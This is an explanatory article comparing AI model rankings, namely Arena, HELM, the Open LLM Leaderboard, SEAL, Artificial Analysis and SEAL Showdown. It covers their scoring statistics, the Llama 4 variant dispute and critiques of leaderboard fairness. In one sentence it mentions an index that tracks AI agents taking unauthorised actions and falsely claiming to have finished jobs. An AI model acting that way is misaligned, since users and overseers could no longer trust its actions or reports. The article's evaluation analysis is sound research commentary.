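# LMArena compared with other AI model rankings: HELM, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SEAL, Artificial Analysis and OpenRouter

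## How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Several organisations publish rankings of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best known is Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Researchers mainly from the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Companies consult such rankings when choosing a model to build on, and a high place can help a laboratory raise money or launch a product.

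Open-ended tasks make AI models hard to rank. A short program can mark a multiple-choice exam, but no simple rule can mark a letter of condolence or a plan for a week in Lisbon, because good answers differ. The traditional solution is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with the same scoring rule for every model. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they become less useful over time. Test questions or their answers end up in the models' training data (contamination), so a high score may only reflect memory. Eventually the best models also all score near the top, and the test no longer separates them (saturation). Some testers use a model judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. This makes it possible to mark open-ended questions, though the judge has biases of its own.

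Arena has five main rivals. Stanford University's HELM tests models on a broad set of academic benchmarks and reports several measures for each. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) on a common set of benchmarks. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, publishes the SEAL leaderboards, which mostly use private test questions, and SEAL Showdown, which is based on votes. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines test scores into an index and reports it alongside price and speed. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, ranks models by how much text its customers send through them.

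### The founders' case

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by the research collective that built the site, made the argument for votes about a week after launch. Since nobody could easily write a program to judge open-ended answers, people would have to do it, and they would do it by comparing answers in pairs. The collective wanted a system that could cope with more models than anyone could test against each other, place a newcomer after relatively few trials, and still produce a single order. Existing evaluations, in its view, rarely managed all of that. It singled out HELM and the lm-evaluation-harness, a toolkit for running academic tests, as "not effective at evaluating open-ended questions". Its comparison looked like this:

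| Evaluation | Source of questions | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, lm-evaluation-harness | Academic datasets | Program | Basic metrics |
| OpenAI's evals project | Mixed | Program or model | Basic metrics |
| Alpaca evaluation | Self-instruct test set | Human | Win rate |
| Vicuna evaluation | Written by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Win rate |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' prompts | Users | Elo ratings |

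The comparison is fair within its limits, but its columns cover the features on which Arena differs most from the other rankings. A column for repeatability would have favoured HELM, since anyone can rerun its fixed tests, which isn't possible with Arena's crowd votes.

The first ranking was based on only 4,700 votes on nine models. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that LMSYS had trained itself, came first with 1169 points, and StableLM came last with 858. The scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The 311-point gap implied that Vicuna would win about 86% of its matchups with StableLM. Differences that large are easy to detect with a few thousand votes, but Arena's leading models are now much closer together.

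### From a vote to a score

A visitor types a prompt of any kind. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can vote for one, press "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation until one model seems better. The names appear only after the vote, and the site does not count votes cast while the names are visible.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' full account of the method, explains that voters are asked only to compare two answers because it is hard to hold thousands of people to one grading scale, whereas most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most votes recorded a reaction to a single answer from each model.

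Arena then filters the votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), one filter removes about 10% of votes because their prompts appear too often. Another removes a little under 4%, from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity. Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from users whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

What remains goes into a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor one strength score, from which the chance of beating any other follows. If two models have scores *a* and *b* on the Elo scale, the first should win with probability

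P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400)).

The fit finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. LMSYS at first used the chess method, which adjusts two ratings after every game: new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result), where K is a constant. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the games. This method suits players who improve or decline, but a model with fixed parameters does neither, so it makes more sense to fit all the votes at once. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry scores because they are better statistical estimates. The fit also gives less weight to pairs that meet often, so that a popular match-up does not dominate the result.

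Each score has a confidence interval, a margin that narrows as votes accumulate. Arena (2026) published a table on 22 November covering 427 models and 9.2 million votes. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gave the margins and vote counts for the same scores. The last column below uses the formula to convert the score gaps into expected wins for the leader.

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected win rate |
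|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |

A user who compared the first model with the tenth a hundred times would prefer the tenth about 46 times. The scores were even closer in early September, when IT之家 listed the first two models at 1507 and 1505, which gives the leader an expected win rate of 50.3%. The tenth model had 1492 points, and the leader would beat it 52.2% of the time. Models much further down the ranking would lose to the leader more often. Granite 4.1 8B, a small open-weight model with 1305 points, would lose to the November leader about 78% of the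 time.

Chiang and colleagues proposed a ranking that accounts for the margins, in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. With the November margins, the first four models tie for first place and the tenth moves up to fourth. Arena shows the plain order with a "rank spread" beside it, according to its help pages. Headlines usually use the plain rank.

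People tend to like long, well-formatted answers, so a model can gain votes that way without being more useful. Arena also adjusts for this with style control, which adds a term to the fit for the difference between the two answers in length and formatting (headings, lists, bold type), estimates how much that difference sways voters, and removes the effect from the scores. LMArena described its wider aim as separating preference into parts such as tone, helpfulness and emotional resonance. Style control may remove some real merit when an answer is longer because it is more complete, and it doesn't correct for habits it doesn't measure, such as flattery. In August 2025 Arena went back to the plain Bradley-Terry fit on its web-search board because it had noticed that style affected votes differently there.

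In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena again added a term to the fit for each bias.

### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

All of this assumes that the model on the site is the one the public can use. That was not the case in early April 2025, when Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick went to second place and users who tried it could not see why. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta appeared to have entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality". Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's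 interpretation of the rules was not what Arena expected of providers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released version to the site.

That version stood 260th in Arena's table of November 2026. Most of the fall came from a year and a half of newer models pushing everything down, but age doesn't explain why it ranked below older models such as the GPT-4o of May 2024, at 236th, and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024, at 239th. Meta's chat-tuned entry had been second in a field that contained both. Surge AI, which sells evaluation data and so competes with Arena, described the entry's answers as padded with bullet points, bold text and emojis. It also said it disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it had examined, whereas Chiang and colleagues had found that the crowd agreed well with experts. Surge has a commercial reason to think otherwise, but the Maverick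 episode suggests that presentation could win a great many votes.

The same spring, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the trouble went well beyond one company. They gathered records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, and collected more battles from the site themselves to identify unreleased models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes models that Arena ranks. They disclosed this and explained that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

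"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta had 27 private variants on the site in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Providers could test such variants and publish only the best. The paper also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On some days up to 34% of battles featured a given model from OpenAI or Google, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen AI. Over the whole period OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The organisers had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, although their official list of retired models had 47 names. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. A retired model's score is based on old votes against old opponents, which makes it less safe to compare with the scores of current models.

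In its reply, Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Part of this disagreement came from how open models were counted. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings its total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The site did show the best models more often, whoever made them, because users wanted to try them. In response to the criticism about secrecy, Arena pointed out that it had published its rules on private tests in March 2024. Those rules (LMSYS, 2024) let a provider test a model anonymously and withdraw it. Arena still promised to state explicitly that providers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

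The most important disagreement is over how much a company gains by picking its best score. If it enters 50 equally good versions, each score is their true strength plus some luck, and the highest will on average be about 2.25 standard errors above the true strength. A margin of ±10 points, if it is the usual 95% interval, means a standard error of about 5, so the highest score would be about 11 points too high. Arena also estimated a gain of about 11 points, after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and dismissed the paper's figure of 100 or more as the product of a simulation with an arbitrary spread. Arena seems right about that, and right that this kind of luck fades as new votes come in. But 11 points is not minimal at the top of the table, where it separated tenth place from third in November 2026.

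Luck is the smaller part of the problem. If the 27 variants really differ, the winner is the one that Arena's voters like best, and its lead does not fade with more votes. Arena sees nothing wrong with this, since a good ranking helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues think it leads companies to build models that please one particular group of voters. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a model as the judge, with no human votes. The experiment therefore does not measure a gain on Arena itself, though it makes one plausible. Willison complained that Arena's first public response had skipped the point about cherry-picking, and that the public could have learned something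 from the hidden scores about how well each company was doing.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Under the policy Arena (2026) updated on 30 April, a provider that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make the model public within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model. This rule would have applied to Maverick. The policy does not require companies to publish the scores of variants they drop, which was Singh and colleagues' first request.

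### One score for many tastes

Even with honest entries and fair sampling, it is unclear what a single score can represent. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, a January 2026 paper by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, frames this question in terms of social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its example has six models, *a* to *f*, and two imaginary populations.

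In the first population, 60% of people rank the models *a, b, c, d, e, f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The second population consists of ten equal groups with more mixed tastes. Everyone in it has *a*, *b* or *c* as a favourite and puts *f* fourth. Yet in both populations, the model with the earlier letter wins every pairing 60 to 40. A Bradley-Terry fit uses only those pairwise counts, so it returns the order *a* to *f* both times.

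That list is good for the second population, because anyone who tries the top three will find a favourite. In the first population, 40% of people will try the three models they like least, and their favourite is ranked last. The vote counts hint at a problem because they don't fit Bradley-Terry. If *a* beats *b* by 60 to 40 and *b* beats *c* by 60 to 40, *a* should beat *c* by about 69 to 31, but here it wins only 60 to 40. Both populations produce this misfit, so we can't use it to tell which one is voting.

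Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. A top *k* passes if no model outside it is preferred to all *k* by more than 1/*k* of users. The first population fails at *k* = 3, since 40% prefer *f* to all of the top three and the limit is a third. In experiments that drew on Arena data, the Bradley-Terry ranking could fail too. Their alternative needs several votes from the same person, because only those show which users agree with each other. It guarantees a limit of only roughly 16/*k* instead of 1/*k*, which is above 100% for a top ten and so excludes nothing, but it did much better in their experiments. The objection seems hard to avoid for any ranking that treats each vote as if it came from the same average person. How badly it affects Arena depends on how much its users' preferences differ.

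Arena has responded to differences in what users want by publishing more leaderboards. In November 2025 it added one for expert-level prompts, which make up about 5.5% of all prompts, and eight for occupational fields such as law and medicine. These leaderboards help when people want different things because they do different work, but they help less when two lawyers want different things from the same question.

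Some of the newer boards do not rely on votes alone. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks that they carry out with tools, using signals such as file downloads, retries and users' disapproval. An Alignment Index followed in October and tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a job. A model's rank can differ considerably between boards. In late November, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth for text but first for both web development and agent work. Rankings on these newer boards also depend more on how measures are defined than a simple vote does. Many models changed rank in October when Arena rewrote its measure of command-line errors and began using a model judge to detect them.

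### Who pays

Chatbot Arena began as a research project and moved to its own site in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a way to give it more independence. It became a company the following year and promised that the ranking would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider", as quoted in Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. In September 2025 the company started to sell AI Evaluations, a service that gives laboratories and other businesses detailed results from its voters. Customers also get samples of the underlying feedback (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). Customers pay by use, so the income could shrink quickly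 if they left.

The companies that Arena ranks are therefore among its customers. TechCrunch highlighted this conflict of interest in its headline, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, and the founders responded by pointing to what they call "structural neutrality". TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) reasoned that selling the top place, even for hundreds of millions of dollars, would destroy the reason anyone follows the company. Sacra's analyst note *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that a loss of trust would hurt Arena more than it would hurt competitors such as Surge AI, because they use public rankings to advertise other products, while Arena's ranking is its product.

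That is a decent argument against outright bribery, which would be hard to keep secret, but it is weaker against a milder advantage that needs no secrecy. A laboratory that buys more evaluations learns more about what Arena's voters like and can train its next model accordingly, without anyone at Arena altering a score.

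## Rankings built from set tests: HELM, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SEAL and Artificial Analysis

Rankings built from set tests don't use votes, so a company can't improve its position by appealing to voters. Whoever runs the ranking picks the questions, words the prompts, decides how to mark the answers and combines several scores into one. Each of these choices can change the order of the models, and most criticism of these rankings concerns one of them.

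### HELM

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, in November 2022. At the time, developers chose which benchmarks to test their own models on. Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) said that models were "not compared on a unified standard" and that nobody measured fairness or the capacity for disinformation in a consistent way.

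CRFM's solution was a grid of scenarios and metrics. A scenario was a task with a dataset, such as answering questions about film scripts. The seven kinds of metric were accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to typos and rewording, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. According to *HELM Benchmark*, a reference article on systems-analysis.ru, the researchers filled 98 of the 112 cells for 16 core scenarios and 30 models. Before HELM, developers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of those scenarios, and HELM raised the figure to 96%. The researchers spent about $38,000 on fees to model providers and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open models.

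HELM also publishes every prompt and response. This matters because small differences in prompting can make two scores on the same benchmark incomparable. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) pointed out that developers were using non-standard prompts for the results they reported on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and gave Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example. Readers can check HELM's transcripts to see whether a model gave a wrong answer or wrote the right one in the wrong format.

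In *HELM Lite*, a lighter version of HELM from December 2023, Liang, Mai and colleagues reported that GPT-4 Turbo did worse than the older GPT-4 because it followed the formatting instructions less well. They defended the strict marking by arguing that a program reading the output needs the right format. That is fair for software, but a person chatting with the model would hardly notice such errors. HELM Lite also dropped most of HELM's seven metrics. The simple robustness and fairness measures had tracked accuracy closely, and many newer models no longer provided the probabilities needed to check calibration.

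To rank models, Liang and colleagues used the mean win rate: the share of other models that a model beats on each scenario, averaged over the scenarios. They thought it dubious to average accuracy with, say, a translation score in different units, and counting wins avoids this. But a win rate depends on who else is in the pool, as they acknowledged. Suppose that models A and B tie, and then C joins them:

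| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate with C | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 65 |
| C | 75 | 40 | | 0.25 | 57.5 |

C beats B on the first test and never beats A, so adding C puts A ahead even though A's and B's scores haven't changed. Win rates also exaggerate small differences. If ten models score within a point of each other, one extra point can take a model from beating none of the others to beating all nine.

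Stanford CRFM gave these two reasons for switching to a plain mean score on HELM Capabilities, the general board it opened in March 2025. That board uses five benchmarks, which CRFM chose partly because the best models had not yet saturated them:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU with up to ten options per question
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions
- IFEval, instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas
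- WildBench, realistic conversations
- Omni-MATH, olympiad-style mathematics

Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean score of 0.679, mainly because of its Omni-MATH result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA, scored 0.674. Using the mean brings back the problem that win rates avoided, since a benchmark with widely spread scores affects the ranking more than one on which all the models score alike.

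WildBench and Omni-MATH need models to judge the answers, and a judge may favour models similar to itself. CRFM therefore used three judges from different companies and averaged their scores. It also replaced the official Omni-MATH judging prompt after people checked a sample and found that the prompt led judges to hallucinate on long, wrong answers.

Even so, a standard procedure does not make a score definitive. On MMLU-Pro, HELM gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 72.9% and DeepSeek v3 68.8%. The benchmark's own leaderboard ranked DeepSeek v3 higher, with 75.9% to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 70.3%. HELM used a sample of 1,000 questions and took its prompt from GPQA, and such choices may explain the reversal.

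Stanford CRFM built *HELM Arabic* (2025) with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. Outsiders can rerun the tests and read the transcripts, which is a better safeguard than a promise of neutrality. However, the partners chose the benchmarks and left out every model whose reasoning mode they couldn't switch off, and rerunning the tests doesn't show how those models would have scored.

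In June 2025 CRFM tried to make testing cheaper by adding adaptive testing, which estimates a model's ability as it goes and picks the most informative next question. The statistics resemble Arena's Bradley-Terry model, with a question's difficulty in place of an opponent's strength. But HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Volunteers keep the software running, and the official leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* cites a "lack of bandwidth" for ending support of research collaborations, but doesn't explain the decision as a whole. The last release of HELM Capabilities was in November 2025, so the leaderboard can't help anyone choose between the models of late 2026.

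### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face built the Open LLM Leaderboard for a similar reason but with a simpler design. One of its research teams had found it nearly impossible to reproduce published scores, because papers and marketing releases often gave no usable code and used prompts that made the model look better. The company therefore ran all the tests itself, with the same questions in the same order, on the same hardware and with the same version of the lm-evaluation-harness. It accepted only open-weight models, but almost anyone could submit one. By the time the leaderboard closed, Hugging Face had evaluated more than 11,000 models, according to its *OpenEvals* page.

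After a year, the tests had become less useful. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* described three problems. Models had reached human-level scores on several benchmarks, including MMLU. Some developers had fine-tuned models on data that included TruthfulQA and the maths set GSM8K. Some benchmarks also contained errors. For example, GSM8K's setup treated a colon as the end of an answer, which penalised wordy models.

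Version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, released in June 2024, replaced the original benchmarks with six harder ones. HELM Capabilities later included three of them, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval. The others were MuSR (murder mysteries and similar puzzles of about 1,000 words), the hardest problems from the MATH competition set, and BIG-Bench Hard (23 reasoning tasks).

Hugging Face also began to correct for guessing. A model that picks at random gets about 25% on a four-choice test but nothing on an open-ended maths problem, so raw averages flatter weak models on multiple-choice tests. The new formula was

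rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score).

A raw score of 40% on a four-choice test becomes 100 × 15/75 = 20. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, second on the new board, had a rescaled score of 4.92 on GPQA, so it answered only about 29% of the questions correctly.

Correcting for chance can reverse the ranking of two models. In Hugging Face's example, model A scores 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a two-choice test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw averages, 26 to 25. After rescaling, A's 52 becomes 4, and B's 40 becomes 0 because it is worse than chance. B then leads on the averages, 5 to 2. Rescaling also changes how much each test counts, since an extra raw point becomes two points on a two-choice test and 1.33 on a four-choice test but stays one point on an open-ended test.

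Some models moved by up to 50 places between the two versions. *Benchmarks 201*, a Latent Space podcast episode with the leaderboard's lead maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier, attributed this mainly to overfitting or contamination. That probably explains part of it, but the company had also changed the skills it tested and how it calculated scores, so a fall in rank is weak evidence against any particular model.

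According to tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, another marking problem emerged in February 2025, when Hugging Face found that it had marked correct maths answers wrong because of their format. After it re-marked 3,751 submissions, the average maths score rose by 4.66 percentage points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

The leaderboard closed the next month. In a post on Hugging Face's site on 14 March 2025, the user burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and listed community leaderboards as possible replacements. Burtenshaw argued that sharing the work among many groups would last longer than "leaning on a single company". Cost may also have contributed to the closure. Fourrier had put the public price of the hardware at about $100 an hour, and evaluating a 70-billion-parameter model took around 20 hours, or about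 $2,000. The leaderboard ran on Hugging Face's hardware when other projects weren't using it. One developer replied to the post that people who train their own models now had nowhere to compare them. Most of the suggested leaderboards cover narrower fields and do not fill that gap.

### Fourrier's case for tests

The post's first recommendation was Chatbot Arena, which Fourrier had criticised on the podcast the year before. She argued that set tests are usually reproducible, and fair because every model gets the same treatment. Arenas rely on the wisdom of crowds, which works when people estimate a quantity, such as the weight of a pig, but in her view works much less well for a question like "what is a good answer?". She cited research showing that people often prefer answers that agree with them, and that they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. She also believed that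 most of Arena's voters were American men. She therefore considered an arena a good "sociological experiment" that revealed more about users than about models.

Arena's style control addresses part of this, but it can't detect whether a confident answer is true, so Fourrier's point about factual accuracy still holds. Her claim of fairness is weaker. She said that changing the layout of MMLU questions, without changing their content, had moved scores by as much as 30 points out of 100. Her team also marked multiple-choice questions by checking which option the model gave the highest probability, whereas HELM had the model write the letter of its answer. Both methods treat every model alike but can produce different rankings.

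Fourrier conceded that a multiple-choice test does not measure how well a model writes poetry. She was harsher about using models as judges, because they tend to favor the first answer they see, longer answers and answers from their own family of models. She advised anyone who insists on using one to choose a small open model, so that others can repeat the result, and to ask it only which answer is better. She preferred paid experts working from a clear list of criteria and named Scale AI as the example, though she noted that this is expensive.

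### SEAL

Publishing a test lets others check it but also lets developers train models on it. Fourrier said institutions from certain countries had asked her for the hidden answers to GAIA, a benchmark she helped to build. Scale AI responds to this problem by keeping its questions private. On its *Leaderboards* page, Scale promises datasets that "can't be gamed" and evaluations by vetted experts, with separate rankings for subjects such as coding, mathematics, instruction following and Spanish.

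Scale has to send its private questions to a developer's servers to test a model, and the developer could keep a copy. Scale therefore lists a model only if its developer has not seen the questions before. This rule is sensible but expensive, because a company's next model needs fresh questions. The new model's score is also not directly comparable with the old one's.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent saturation either. On the SEAL boards from the time of GPT-4o, the top five models in mathematics scored between 94.85% and 96.60%, each with a margin of error of more than one percentage point, so the scores were too close to rank the models reliably. In coding, the leader had 1165 points and the next model 1131, with margins of error of roughly 25 to 33 points, several times wider than those at the top of Arena's table.

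HELM lets readers check the questions and answers, but SEAL's questions are private, so readers have to trust Scale, which has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Scale's main business has been selling training data to AI developers. A customer that buys expert-written coding examples from Scale may do better on Scale's expert-written coding questions, even if no test question leaks. In June 2025 Meta also bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. None of this shows that Scale has favoured anyone, but private questions make favouritism harder for outsiders to rule out.

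### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis tests both open-weight and closed models and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, the current one in late November 2026. It gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories, which contain nine benchmarks:

| Category | Benchmark | Task | Marking | Weight |
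|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | Model judges | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows in simulated office apps | Program | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | Model judge | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change code in open-source projects | Program and model judge | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out tasks on a command line | Program | 10% |
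| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific tasks on a command line | Program | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research problems in physics | Program | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions | Accuracy (10%), avoiding invented answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard expert questions | Model compares with the known answer | 10% |

Artificial Analysis argues that its comparison is fair because it tests all models under the same conditions, gives them clear instructions without worked examples, and doesn't mark answers wrong for harmless differences in format. This leniency about format is a deliberate contrast with HELM Lite. The firm is confident that its index is a more useful synthesis than "any other metric in existence today".

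AA-Briefcase shows how far these tests have moved from multiple choice. A model gets a business problem with folders of spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts, and has up to 500 steps to produce the requested files. Model judges check each file against pass-or-fail criteria and compare pairs of submissions on the quality of their analysis and how professional they look. Artificial Analysis combines all these results into a single score on the Elo scale, using a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. The pairwise comparisons work much like Arena's, with models voting instead of people, and they reward presentation by design.

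To fit that score into the index, the firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. An Elo of 1500 gives (1500 − 500) / 2000 = 0.5, which at the benchmark's 15% weight adds 7.5 points to an index with a maximum of 100. A lead of 100 Elo points on this benchmark adds only 0.75 points. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's Elo when it adds the model, so models added later can't change old index scores the way model C changed the win rates above.

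To limit bias, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It assigns each check or comparison to one judge and balances the assignments, whereas HELM averaged three judges' scores for every answer. This is cheaper and dilutes any favouritism, but doesn't remove it. If judges favour models from their own company, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each benefit about a third of the time, while Meta and the Chinese laboratories don't benefit at all.

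The weights are a matter of judgement. If one model scores 60 in coding and 40 in science, and another scores 40 in coding and 60 in science, they tie under the present weights. If coding counted for 30% and science for 20%, the first would lead by two points. The number of questions in each test matters too. CritPt has only 40 problems in the index, so each is worth a quarter of a point, about 75 times as much as a correct answer to one of AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions. Because the weights are public, readers who care mostly about coding can apply their own.

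To limit contamination, the firm runs AutomationBench on 657 tasks that the benchmark's makers have kept private. It deals with saturation by replacing the tests. None of the nine benchmarks in version 5.0.1 of the index was among the five on HELM Capabilities or the six on the second Open LLM Leaderboard, although those boards opened only in 2025 and 2024 respectively. Replacing tests means the index can keep separating the best models, but scores from different versions aren't comparable.

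## Rankings built from a different public and from paid use: SEAL Showdown and OpenRouter

The questions in a fixed test reflect what the tester thinks is worth asking. SEAL Showdown and OpenRouter, like Arena, let users decide what to ask and rank models by those users' choices. Showdown collects votes from people who are already chatting with a model for their own purposes. OpenRouter counts how much text its customers, mainly developers, run through each model.

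### How Showdown collects votes

Scale AI launched Showdown on 22 September 2025. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025), a product manager at Scale, argued that the most popular public leaderboards "rely heavily on hobbyist participation" and so can misrepresent how well models serve everyone else. Gu did not name Arena but clearly meant to include it.

Showdown runs inside a chat app that gives Scale's contributors free access to many companies' models. A user picks a model, talks to it about anything, and can switch to another at any time. Occasionally the app offers a comparison, which the user can skip before seeing either answer. A user who accepts sees the current model's next answer beside one from a challenger, with both names hidden, and chooses "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad". The app then reveals the names, continues the conversation from the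 winning answer and suggests switching to the winner.

On Arena, by contrast, most votes come from people who opened the site to compare models, and the site picks both models. In Showdown, the challenger continues a conversation that another model began. This is closer to ordinary use but may give the current model an advantage, since the user chose it and its earlier answers are on the screen. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a Bradley-Terry fit with an extra term for this possible advantage, much like the one Arena added when it began counting votes from one-model chats in 2026. Scale also prioritizes pairs of models with few votes, because otherwise the app's most popular model, GPT-4.1 at the time, would have appeared in far too many comparisons.

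Showdown's voters preferred longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale's style control adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Voters also preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale suspected that they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time, like adjusting for length, may hide some real differences in quality, because slower models may also write better answers.

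These adjustments can change which model ranks first. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first without style control and fourth with it, and adjusting for length alone was enough to cause that drop. In an analysis of more models that Scale published two months later, it ranked first without style control and twelfth with it.

### Who votes on Showdown

Gu called Showdown's rankings "representative" and said the voters came from more than 100 countries, but Scale AI's own figures show a much narrower group. The median user was 31, and only 7.4% were 55 or older. Asia has nearly 60% of the world's people but supplied 32.3% of users, while North America supplied 25.0%.

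Scale also reported that 88.6% of users had a college degree. That figure is too high because Scale's definitions, given in its appendix, include people who are still enrolled, and they make up 32% of users. About 57% are working graduates or have reached doctoral level. Almost nine in ten users had at least started higher education.

All of them came from Outlier, the platform through which Scale pays people to produce training data for AI models. Their votes are unpaid. In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), Gu said that contributors see taking part as a perk because they get to use models that would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month. People who work on AI training data may not be hobbyists, but they aren't typical of the general public, and some may have learned to judge answers by the guidelines they follow at work.

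Scale has better evidence that a few enthusiasts don't dominate the vote. About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3% of the total. English accounted for 64.8% of prompts, compared with 77% of Arena's conversations in early 2024. Only 12.4% of prompts were about coding, and most were no harder than undergraduate level. Showdown therefore seems to capture everyday chat among a varied group of educated young adults. To represent the public, Scale would have to give more weight to underrepresented groups, but its published formula counts every vote equally.

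Because Scale knows its contributors' backgrounds, it can publish separate rankings by country, age, language and education, which partly solves the problem of using one score for many tastes. At launch, ChatGPT led in Europe, while Gemini tied with ChatGPT and Claude for first place in Africa, in Oceania and among users over 50. Those ties may be due more to a shortage of votes than to taste. Showdown uses the margin-based ranking that Chiang and colleagues proposed for Arena, and a small group's votes give wide margins, which make it harder to separate the leaders. Africa had 8.6% of the users and Oceania 2.1%.

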